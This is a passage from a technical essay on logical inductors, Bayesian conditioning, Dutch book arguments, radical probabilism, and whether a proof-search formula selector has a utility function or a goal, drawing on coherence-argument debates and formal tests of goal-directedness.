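The theorem holds, roughly, because a trader can use the original market to make bets on φ that are called off if ψ is false. On day 50, a trader can buy one share of "φ and ψ" for 0.3 and sell 0.6 shares of ψ for a total of 0.3, at no net cost. If ψ is false, all the shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If ψ is true, the trader owes 0.6 and holds a share that pays 1 if φ is true, so it has in effect bought φ for 0.6. An efficient trader that could exploit the conditional prices could therefore exploit the original market by making such bets. No efficient trader can exploit the original market, so none can exploit the conditional prices.

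The result also covers an infinite list of new axioms, provided that a program can list them efficiently. On day n, the prices are conditioned on the first n axioms. Conditioning can thus turn an inductor for pure logic into one for Peano arithmetic. However, the theorem guarantees nothing if the original theory refutes ψ. Once the deductive process for the enlarged theory has produced a contradiction, no plausible worlds remain in which a trader could make money, so any prices satisfy the criterion. There is therefore no guarantee that an inductor's prices conditional on Fermat's last theorem being false are sensible.

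The limiting prices are coherent, so we can also update them by Bayes' rule in the ordinary way on sentences that the axioms leave open, although no program can compute these prices exactly. For example, we can add symbols to the language that stand for the results of coin tosses, about which arithmetic proves nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limiting prices then give any sequence of results at least as much probability, up to a constant factor, as the *universal semimeasure* does. This is an idealised Bayesian predictor that includes every computable pattern and gives more weight to simple ones.

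Conditioning the universal semimeasure on one more axiom of arithmetic each day fails, because the probability it gives to all the axioms so far tends to 0. The conditional probabilities are then ratios of two numbers that both tend to 0, and they may behave badly. A logical inductor avoids this, since its limiting prices keep the probability of any consistent, computably listed set of axioms above some fixed positive number.

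### Wealth as posterior weight

A *Kelly bettor* divides its whole wealth between the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. In a prediction market with Kelly bettors, money changes hands exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Garrabrant and colleagues liken their approach to work on these markets by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012).

Suppose two such bettors have 1 unit each. The first gives a sentence a probability of 0.8, so it spends 0.8 on "true" shares, which pay if the sentence is true, and 0.2 on "false" shares, which pay if it is false. The second gives the sentence a probability of 0.4, so it spends 0.4 on "true" shares and 0.6 on "false" shares. Of the 2 units in the market, 1.2 are on "true", so the price of the sentence is 1.2/2 = 0.6. At that price, the first bettor gets 0.8/0.6 = 4/3 "true" shares and the second gets 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

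If the sentence proves true, the bettors have 4/3 and 2/3 units, or 2/3 and 1/3 of the total. Bayes' rule gives the same fractions if we treat the bettors as two hypotheses with equal prior probability. The first has a posterior probability of (0.5 × 0.8)/0.6 = 2/3, and the second has (0.5 × 0.4)/0.6 = 1/3.

| | First bettor | Second bettor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth before | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share if the sentence is true | 2/3 | 1/3 |
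| Share if the sentence is false | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The price also behaves like a Bayesian forecast. If the bettors hold the same two opinions about a second sentence, its price after the first proves true is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67.

Under other betting rules, traders' wealth does not match a posterior probability. The earlier market about powers of 3 used such a rule, and its price took until day 49 to reach 0.97. If both traders had been Kelly bettors with the same opinions and starting money, the market would have learned the same pattern faster, with the price going from 1/3 to 1/2 on day 2, 3/4 on day 3 and about 0.98 on day 5.

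A trader in a logical inductor can correct one small inconsistency without predicting anything. For example, a trader that buys φ at 0.4 and "not φ" at 0.3 is sure to gain 0.3, however likely φ is. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as one of the main differences between logical inductors and methods that combine the forecasts of several experts.

The wealth of such a trader can't be the posterior probability of a hypothesis, because a hypothesis gains weight in one outcome only by losing it in another. For instance, the first Kelly bettor gains 1/3 of a unit if the sentence is true and loses 1/2 if it is false, so at a price of 0.6 its expected gain is 0.6 × 1/3 − 0.4 × 1/2 = 0. But the trader that buys both φ and "not φ" gains in every outcome. Also, in Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, a trader's money sets only the maximum size of its bets, and it can bet any amount up to that.

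### A Dutch book over time

The usual defence of conditioning is a Dutch book argument, like the one for the laws of probability but with the bets spread over two days. A reference page from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, traces it to the philosopher David Lewis in the 1970s and lists Ian Hacking among its critics and Brian Skyrms among its defenders.

Suppose someone prices "φ and ψ" at 0.3 and ψ at 0.5, and plans to price φ at 0.7 if she learns ψ. Conditioning would require 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A bookmaker who knows her plan can proceed as follows.

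1. Today, he buys a share of "φ and ψ" from her for 0.3 and sells her 0.7 shares of ψ for 0.35. He is now 0.05 ahead.
2. If ψ turns out to be false, all these shares are worthless and he keeps the 0.05.
3. If ψ turns out to be true, he owes her 0.7. He sells her a share of φ at her new price of 0.7, which covers the debt. His share of "φ and ψ" now pays whenever φ does, so it covers the share he has just sold.

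She loses 0.05 in every case. If she had planned on a price below 0.6, the bookmaker could have made the opposite trades, so only a planned price of exactly 0.6 avoids a sure loss.

Abram Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* denies that this argument applies to a reasoner who learns by thinking. The bookmaker has to know her future price when he makes the first trades, or he can't tell whether to buy or sell. Suppose her price after learning ψ is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.5, depending on a calculation nobody has finished. The same trades gain him 0.05 if the price is 0.7 but lose him 0.15 if it is 0.5. They also gain him 0.05 if ψ is false, which has probability 0.5, so on average he makes nothing.

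The argument therefore shows only that someone who knows how she will respond to ψ should plan to condition on it, and that someone who doesn't know should make sure her possible later prices, given ψ, average 0.6. The results on self-trust showed that the inductor learns to respect averages of this kind in its expectations about its own later prices.

The strongest objection is that an inductor is a fixed program, so a bookmaker could in principle compute its next price and run the Dutch book after all. But computing the price may take as long as running the inductor, and with that much time the bookmaker could also compute the digits of π that the bets are about. The criterion protects the inductor only against efficient traders. If an efficient trader could reliably predict these price changes, it could profit from them repeatedly, and the inductor would have to correct them.

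### Radical probabilism

The name of Demski's essay comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who reached similar views without any interest in logical uncertainty. In a talk on the subject, Demski calls Jeffrey's philosophy "more or less the same insight" as the one behind logical induction.

Jeffrey argued against the doctrine that conditioning is the only rational way to change one's mind. The doctrine assumes that all reasons for change are observations and that observations are certain once made. It also assumes *rigidity*, which means that learning ψ leaves every probability given ψ unchanged. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, a philosophical paper on Jeffrey's view, treats conditioning as appropriate when experience makes a proposition certain and rigidity holds. The inductor in the table violates rigidity, because its price for φ given ψ rises from 0.60 to 0.75.

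Jeffrey first dropped the assumption that observations are certain. Suppose a quick test makes it 90% likely that a large number is prime, and let ψ be the sentence that it is prime. If φ has probability 0.6 given ψ and 0.2 given "not ψ", *Jeffrey conditioning* gives φ the weighted average 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. This is the same as ordinary conditioning when ψ becomes certain, but unlike ordinary conditioning, Jeffrey conditioning can depend on the order of updates. In an example from *Radical Probabilism*, a reasoner sets the probability of B to 0.6 and then that of A to 0.6. The second update raises the probability of B to about 0.615. If the order is reversed, A ends at about 0.615 instead.

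He then gave up rigidity too, which allows almost any single change of mind. Demski calls such changes "fluid updates". For example, someone who came across a convincing proof that P = NP might have no plan for what to believe next and would have to think it over.

In the long run, a logical inductor's beliefs must still settle down and become well calibrated. Bayesian conditioning guarantees neither if the truth is missing from the hypotheses under consideration. In Demski's example, a Bayesian considers two hypotheses about a coin, both of them wrong. Suppose one gives heads probability 1/3 and the other 2/3, while the coin is fair. The lead of heads over tails wanders at random and returns to zero infinitely often. Each time, the two hypotheses are equally probable again and the next toss raises one of them to 2/3, so the Bayesian's beliefs never settle.

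If distant binary digits of π behave like a fair coin, the same would happen to a market with two Kelly bettors that held these views about them. The price of "the next digit is 1" would spend long periods near 2/3 and others near 1/3. A third trader could sell near 2/3 and buy near 1/3, gaining about 1/6 per share on average. A logical inductor always includes such traders, so its price for these digits must approach 1/2 even if no trader began with the hypothesis that the probability is 1/2.

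A Bayesian can answer that the two hypotheses were badly chosen and that a better prior would include the fair coin. That fixes this case, but to avoid the problem in general she would need a prior that covers every pattern she might meet. A fully coherent prior over facts about arithmetic would already contain the answers.

### Proof search

To condition on B, we discard every possibility in which B is false and then scale up the weights of the rest until they add up to 1. A proof-search selector does only the first step, because it has no weights to scale.

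Formula D shows the difference. It is the last digit of 3^(10^50 + 2), divided by 9, and that digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9. Suppose the selector proves that the digit isn't 1, because the exponent is not a multiple of 4, and then runs out of time. The certified lower bound on D rises from 1/9 to 1/3, but the selector still returns A, which is worth 0.6.

A reasoner who had treated the four digits as equally likely would now give 1/3 to each of 3, 7 and 9. Her estimate for D would rise from 0.556 to (3 + 7 + 9)/27, or about 0.704. This exceeds the 0.683 for C, so she would return D, which is in fact the best formula. Her weights are closer to Good's evolving probabilities than to those of a coherent reasoner, who would have been certain of the 9 from the start.

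The selector doesn't require anyone to justify a choice of weights, and it can't be Dutch-booked, because it doesn't offer bets on anything unproved. If its theory is sound, it also never rules out the truth. But it makes no use of a proof that narrows the possibilities without raising a bound. For example, if it had ruled out the 7 instead of the 1, its bound on D would have stayed at 1/9.

### Finding a Bayesian model in a system

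A Kelly market follows Bayes' rule without anyone having to write the rule into it. This raises the question of when a physical system contains a Bayesian model. John Wentworth considers this question for a simple family, *naive Bayes* models, in his 2019 post "Embedded Naive Bayes". These models have a hidden fact and several pieces of evidence that are independent of one another given that fact. The log odds on the hidden fact are therefore the sum of one term for the prior and one for each piece of evidence.

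A nurse who has never heard of Bayes may be using such a model. Suppose she starts each patient at −3, adds 2 points for a fever and 1 for a cough, and subtracts 1 for each of the two that is absent. If each point stands for a doubling of the odds of flu, she starts at odds of 1 to 8, and a patient with both symptoms ends at even odds. Even if her points are badly chosen, she still has a model, though an inaccurate one.

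Some systems can't be read this way. For example, an alarm might sound when exactly one of two sensors fires, and its sounding might raise the log-odds of a fire by d. Under naive Bayes, each sensor then contributes d, so both together should contribute 2d. But the alarm is silent when both sensors fire, just as it is when neither does, so 2d must be 0. The only naive Bayes model that fits is therefore one in which the sensors carry no evidence.

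The two Kelly bettors pass this test. Each true sentence doubles the ratio of the first bettor's wealth to the second's, and each false one divides the ratio by 3, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per sentence. The selector's certified bound fails the test. A proof that D is at least 1/9 raises the bound from 0 to 1/9 on its own, but doesn't change it once the selector has a proof that D is 1. If each proof contributed a separate term, the proof that D is at least 1/9 would contribute the same amount in both cases.

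The independence assumption makes the test harder to pass. Without it, any system whose output lies between 0 and 1 fits some Bayesian model, because we can assign any positive probabilities to the possible inputs and treat the output as the probability of a hidden fact given those inputs. Both a logical inductor's price for a sentence and a thermostat's reading, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, would then pass.

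## Does it have a utility function?

The phrase "utility function" can mean at least three things: a function that someone gives a program as input, a function that represents a set of consistent choices, or a goal that a system itself pursues. A selector has a utility function in the first sense, because it receives one as input. Whether a utility function can represent its choices is a mathematical question, and the answer differs between proof search and logical inductors. Whether a selector has a goal of its own depends on how we test for goals.

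### A function supplied as input

A list of formulas is a utility function in the input sense because it assigns a number to every option. The program adds only the rule that larger numbers are better.

Suppose we keep the program the same but replace every formula on the four-formula list with 1 minus that formula. A becomes 0.4 and D becomes 0, so the best formula on the old list is now the worst. The proof-search selector certifies 0.4 for the new version of A and returns it unless it can prove a higher bound for B or C. Only the selector's input has changed, as when a route planner's user switches from the shortest route to the fastest.

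The selector's choices may not maximise the input function. D and the formula "1" have the same value, so any function of values alone ranks them equally. But until the selector finds the argument about the exponent, it returns A rather than D, even though it would return "1" rather than A.

### A function that represents choices

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when a utility function can summarise a person's choices between lotteries. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries, and her preferences must not be circular. If she prefers P to Q and Q to R, some lottery between P and R must be exactly as good as Q. By the *independence* axiom, if she prefers P to Q, she must also prefer a coin toss between P and R to one between Q and R.

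If her choices satisfy these axioms, we can give each outcome a number so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average. Suppose an apple gets 1 and a banana gets 0. If she is indifferent between an orange and a lottery with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a banana, the orange gets 0.7. The numbers summarise her choices, and she doesn't need to have them in her head.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with known probabilities. Leonard Savage dropped this requirement in 1954 and gave axioms under which choices reveal both a person's probabilities and her utilities. His version is the relevant one for formulas because the selector isn't given probabilities for the digits of π.

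### Why proof search fits no expectation

Let X be one-ninth of an uncomputed digit of π, and let Y = 1 − X. The selector can prove very little about X or Y alone, but their average is exactly 0.5 whatever the digit is.

| Formula | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|
| X | 0 |
| Y | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (X + Y)/2 | 0.5 |

The selector therefore prefers 0.4 to both X and Y, but prefers the average of X and Y to 0.4. If these choices maximised an expected value E, then E(X) + E(Y) would be 1, since X + Y = 1, and at least one of X and Y would have an expected value of 0.5 or more. The selector would prefer that formula to 0.4, but it rejects both. This contradiction arises for every assignment of probabilities to the digits, including the one that gives probability 1 to the true digit.

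The example rules out maximising expected value, but it does not rule out every utility function u, because the selector might be averse to risk. Expected utility theory lets people prefer a sure 0.4 to a gamble that averages 0.5, since utility need not be proportional to value. If going from 0 to 0.4 matters much more than going from 0.4 to 1, rejecting both X and Y is reasonable.

A longer argument does. Suppose one formula is worth 1 if the digit is even and b if it is odd, where b is below 1, and a second formula has these values swapped. Both have a certified bound of b, so the selector prefers a slightly larger sure value, b + s, to either.

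Exactly one of the two formulas is worth 1 and the other is worth b, so their expected utilities add up to u(1) + u(b). At least one of them therefore reaches the halfway point between u(b) and u(1), and u(b + s) must be higher still. Each step of size s thus covers more than half of the remaining distance to u(1), and ten steps up from 0 leave less than 1/1024 of the distance from u(0) to u(1). Since s can be as small as we like, any number of steps can fit between 0 and 0.1. That would leave no distance between u(0.1) and u(1), but the selector prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0.1, so no utility function fits its choices.

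### Worst-case expectation

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that does allow the choices about X and Y. They were partly motivated by an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are given. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because either red or black must have a probability of at least 1/2.

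Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom and show that the resulting choices can be described using a set of probability distributions instead of one. For each option, the person finds the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, then chooses the option for which this is highest.

Suppose the set contains every distribution over the ten possible values of the digit in X. X has its lowest expectation, 0, when all the probability is on the digit 0, and Y has its lowest, also 0, when all the probability is on 9. The average of X and Y is 0.5 under every distribution. The selector's bounds are these same three values.

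A smaller set gives a less cautious rule. If each digit must have a probability between 0.05 and 0.15, the worst distribution for X gives 0.15 to each digit from 0 to 4 and 0.05 to each of the others. The expected digit is then 3.25, so the worst-case expectation of X is about 0.36, and by symmetry Y has the same worst-case expectation. A chooser with this set would still take a sure 0.4 over either formula, but would take X over a sure 0.3.

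Ortega (2015) describes a class of decision problems in which averaging and worst-case choice are both limiting cases. A common formula with these two limits values an uncertain X at

−(1/b) · ln E(e^(−bX))

where b measures caution. If the ten digits are equally likely, this is close to 0.5 when b is near 0. It falls to 0.45 at b = 1, 0.19 at b = 10 and 0.023 at b = 100. At every finite b, the choices maximise expected utility for a curved utility function. Only in the limit, where the figure reaches the certified bound of 0, does this stop being true.

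Even the worst-case rule doesn't exactly describe proof search at a finite stage. Suppose the selector has proved bounds of 0.3 for one formula and 0.5 for another. The worst-case expectation of their average must be at least 0.4, but the selector's bound for the average stays at 0 until the selector finds a separate proof. The mismatch disappears only once the search has found all such proofs.

### Does failing the axioms cost anything?

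A common argument for maximising expected utility is that anyone who does not can end up with a *dominated* strategy, one that some other available strategy is certain to beat. The selector can end up with such a strategy. Suppose it receives two lists, one with 0.4 and X and the other with 0.4 and Y. It returns 0.4 both times, for a total of 0.8, but returning X and Y would have given a total of 1, whatever the digit.

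However, the loss comes from treating the lists separately. Suppose the selector instead receives one list of complete plans, each worth the average of its two choices.

| Plan | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0.4 from both lists | 0.4 |
| X, then 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4, then Y | 0.2 |
| X, then Y | 0.5 |

It now picks X and Y and loses nothing. It still prefers a sure 0.4 to X alone, so it has not become an expected-utility maximiser.

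This fits the claim in the essay *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless they maximise expected utility. In a comment on the essay, its author says that the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not qualify, and neither do Dutch book arguments. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, derives a utility function from its axioms but doesn't show that breaking an axiom leads to a loss.

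### Choices made from an inductor's expectations

A selector that uses a logical inductor compares numbers called expectations, but on a given day these may not behave like expectations. The day 3 prices that gave B an expectation of 0.6 also give 0.6 to X and Y, but they give 2/3 to the constant 0.4. The selector therefore ranks 0.4 above both X and Y, as proof search does, even though its prices are sensible. The rounding error that causes this soon becomes small, but inconsistent prices can produce the same pattern later, for instance if the inductor assigns expectations of 0.35 to X and 0.38 to Y.

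The pattern cannot last, because an inductor's expectations become linear in the limit. When n is large, its expectations on day n for fresh versions of X and Y add up to nearly 1. From some day on, at least one of them must exceed 0.4, though we can't tell from the theorem when this starts.

The limiting expectations come from a coherent probability distribution. A selector that could use them would maximise expected utility in Savage's sense, with the value of the returned formula as the utility. For a computable formula such as X, the limit is the true value. For undecidable formulas, it remains an average over possibilities. For example, the formula N is 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise. The limiting expectations of N and 1 − N add up to 1, so the selector eventually prefers at least one of these formulas to 0.4. A proof-search selector's bound on each formula stays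 at 0, so it always takes the 0.4.

### Any behaviour maximises something

A utility function in the third sense is a goal that the system itself pursues. Rohin Shah argued that a system does not necessarily have such a goal just because a utility function describes its choices, since every possible behaviour fits some utility function.

His construction defines a function that, for every history of what the system has observed and done, gives 1 to the action the system takes next and 0 to every other action. The system therefore scores 1, the maximum, at every step. This works for a robot that only twitches, and for a program that always returns the first formula on its list.

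It also works for proof search. This is consistent with the argument about X and Y, which shows only that no utility function fits proof search's choices if utility depends solely on the value of the returned formula. Shah's function may also depend on the list and on the act of choosing, so returning 0.4 when X was available counts as a different outcome from returning 0.4 when X was not.

Shah was answering the argument that a very capable AI system would avoid inconsistent choices, so it would look like an expected-utility maximiser, and we should therefore expect it to pursue goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts Shah's point that consistency is compatible with any behaviour. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) also broadly agrees with Shah but describes the issue as more complicated than he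 suggests. Its author later added that he was no longer confident in the two definitions he had used.

Other replies accept the logic but doubt that it settles much. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and goal-directed behaviour. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) treats consistency as a pressure towards consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely. Such a pressure could matter in practice even if no system is logically required to follow it.

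We can block Shah's construction by letting the utility function depend only on states of the world, not on actions or histories. Consider a person who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to get the apple back. We can't justify these trades with such a function, because she ends up where she started but three pennies poorer. Shah replies that we need a separate reason to think a system cares about states of the world.

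Training may supply that reason. If a process rewards systems for the outcomes they bring about, it will tend to weed out systems that spend resources only to end up where they started, even though some utility function over histories ranks that behavior highest. I see no conflict with Shah's argument, because the conclusion rests on facts about training and not on consistency alone.

 A selector's programmer, by contrast, writes its rule directly, so no such pressure shapes what it does.

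### Does a goal predict the behaviour better?

Shah's function is as long as a complete record of the behaviour it describes, so it predicts nothing beyond that record. Ascribing a goal to a system is informative only if the goal is a shorter or better guide than the record to what the system will do. Two formal tests build on this idea, which comes from Dennett's intentional stance.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A *device* description maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* description names a utility function and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for it, with some rate of error. Each approach gives the observed behaviour a probability, averaged over many possible devices or many possible goals. If both approaches start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

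Pr(agent) = G/(G + V)

where G is the probability of the behaviour under the agent descriptions and V is its probability under the device descriptions.

A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because its mechanism is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple.

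Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons, and the possible devices determined each move based on the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was about 4 in a billion. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was a device was about 0.001. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a balloon that far away is hard to reach by simple reactions.

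The result depends on how the test weights the descriptions. If only length counts, a device description can include a general planning program along with the goal. This makes it longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner, which limits how strongly any behaviour can favour "agent". Penalising slow devices avoids this, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because agent descriptions aren't penalised for the time planning takes. Orseau and colleagues suggest an extra penalty on long goals to offset this.

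### Testing a selector

Suppose a proof-search selector receives many lists of four formulas whose values we know, and returns the best formula 70% of the time. The agent description is "it aims at the largest value, with a 30% error rate". This assigns probability 0.7 to the best formula and 0.1 to each of the others, so recording the selector's choices takes about 1.36 bits per list, compared with 2 bits if we have no description and treat all four formulas as equally likely. The device description is "it returns the formula with the largest certified bound after a given number of steps". This predicts every choice exactly, so recording the choices takes 0 bits.

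The goal is therefore informative, but the mechanism is more informative. The device description is longer because it has to specify the axioms, the proof checker and the order of the search. If it is 10,000 bits longer, the agent description is better for about the first 7,400 lists, and the device description is better after that.

A larger budget makes a selector look more like an agent, although it changes only how well the program performs. If the selector returns the best formula 99% of the time, the agent description needs only about 0.097 bits per list and remains the shorter one for about 100,000 lists. A penalty for slow devices would favour the agent description further, since proof search is very slow.

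In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a system by how much better a goal predicts its behaviour than random guessing does. Their model of a system with a goal gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β · utility), where β measures how reliably the system pursues the goal. They choose the β that best fits the behaviour. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the actual choices, minus the same average for a uniform guess.

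In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best model predicts the mouse's choices with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always ran towards the cheese would score the maximum of 0.69, and so would one that always ran away, because the score measures how closely behaviour depends on a goal, whether the mouse pursues it or avoids it.

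If the utility is 1 for returning the best of four listed formulas and 0 for returning any other, the 70% selector scores about 0.45 out of a possible 1.39, and the 99% selector scores about 1.32.

These scores depend heavily on the choice of target:

- **The value of D.** The selector's choice has no effect on what D is worth. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a target it cannot influence.
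- **The selector's own output.** If the utility may be any function of the list and the returned formula, every deterministic selector gets the maximum score, including one that always returns the first formula. This is Shah's construction again. MacDermott and colleagues warn for the same reason against measuring a language model's goals by the text it outputs.
- **The value of the returned formula.** This target gives scores between the extremes, but it is close to being a description of the output.

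Success at an easy task is also little evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a grid with a cliff by enlarging the goal region from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for the true goal fell as the region grew, because more policies did well by accident. Likewise, a selector's success on lists where most formulas have nearly equal values should count as little evidence that it has a goal.

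Both tests look only at behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations, and that examining a system's mechanism might avoid such problems. We can examine a selector's mechanism because we have its source code. The code contains an instruction to return the largest number, but no model of what happens after it returns a formula and, as discussed earlier, no attempt to act on its surroundings. The selector therefore has no goal if a goal has to concern something beyond the program's own output.

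### Utility as description length

John Wentworth's essay *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* shows that we can rewrite any utility function over finitely many outcomes as a probability distribution. An efficient code gives short labels to likely outcomes and long labels to unlikely ones. The ideal label for an outcome x with probability Q(x) has −log₂ Q(x) bits. Given a utility function u, we can define

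Q(x) = 2^(u(x))/S

where S is the sum of 2^(u(x)) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The label for x then has log₂ S − u(x) bits. Since log₂ S is fixed, the action with the highest expected utility is also the one whose outcome takes the fewest bits to describe on average.

For example, suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2. Their probabilities under Q are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and their labels are about 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits long. Each extra unit of utility makes the label one bit shorter. A coin toss between the worst and best outcomes has an average label length of 1.81 bits, the same as getting the middle outcome for certain. Both options also have an expected utility of 1. Multiplying all the utilities by 2 would give a different Q but the same choices.

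If P is the distribution of outcomes that an action leads to, the average number of bits splits into two parts:

average bits = (entropy of P) + (divergence of P from Q)

The entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the divergence measures how far P is from Q. The coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a divergence of 0.81. The certain middle outcome has an entropy of 0 and a divergence of 1.81. Maximising expected utility thus means making the world predictable and similar to Q.

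Beliefs and utilities can both take the form of probabilities, but the formula uses a separate distribution for each. P describes what will happen if the program takes an action, and Q describes what would be desirable. When a model doesn't match the world, a forecaster changes the model, while someone with a goal changes the world. Elizabeth Anscombe made a similar point in 1957 with the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if the shopping list doesn't match the basket, the man has bought the wrong things, and if the detective's list doesn't match, the detective has written down the wrong things.

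The result does show that we can't tell a belief from a utility by its mathematical form, so we have to look at how the program uses it. A logical inductor's prices change to fit the theorems that its deductive process outputs, so they work like the detective's list. The values on a selector's list work like the shopper's list, although the selector can't change a formula's value and can only pick the formula that fits best.

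Rewriting the values as label lengths doesn't make the selector's task easier, because finding the shortest expected label still requires expectations for formulas it has not computed. The result also doesn't turn proof search into expected-utility maximisation. A certified lower bound on a formula's value becomes a certified upper bound on its label's length, so the proof-search selector returns the formula with the smallest upper bound, not the smallest expected length.
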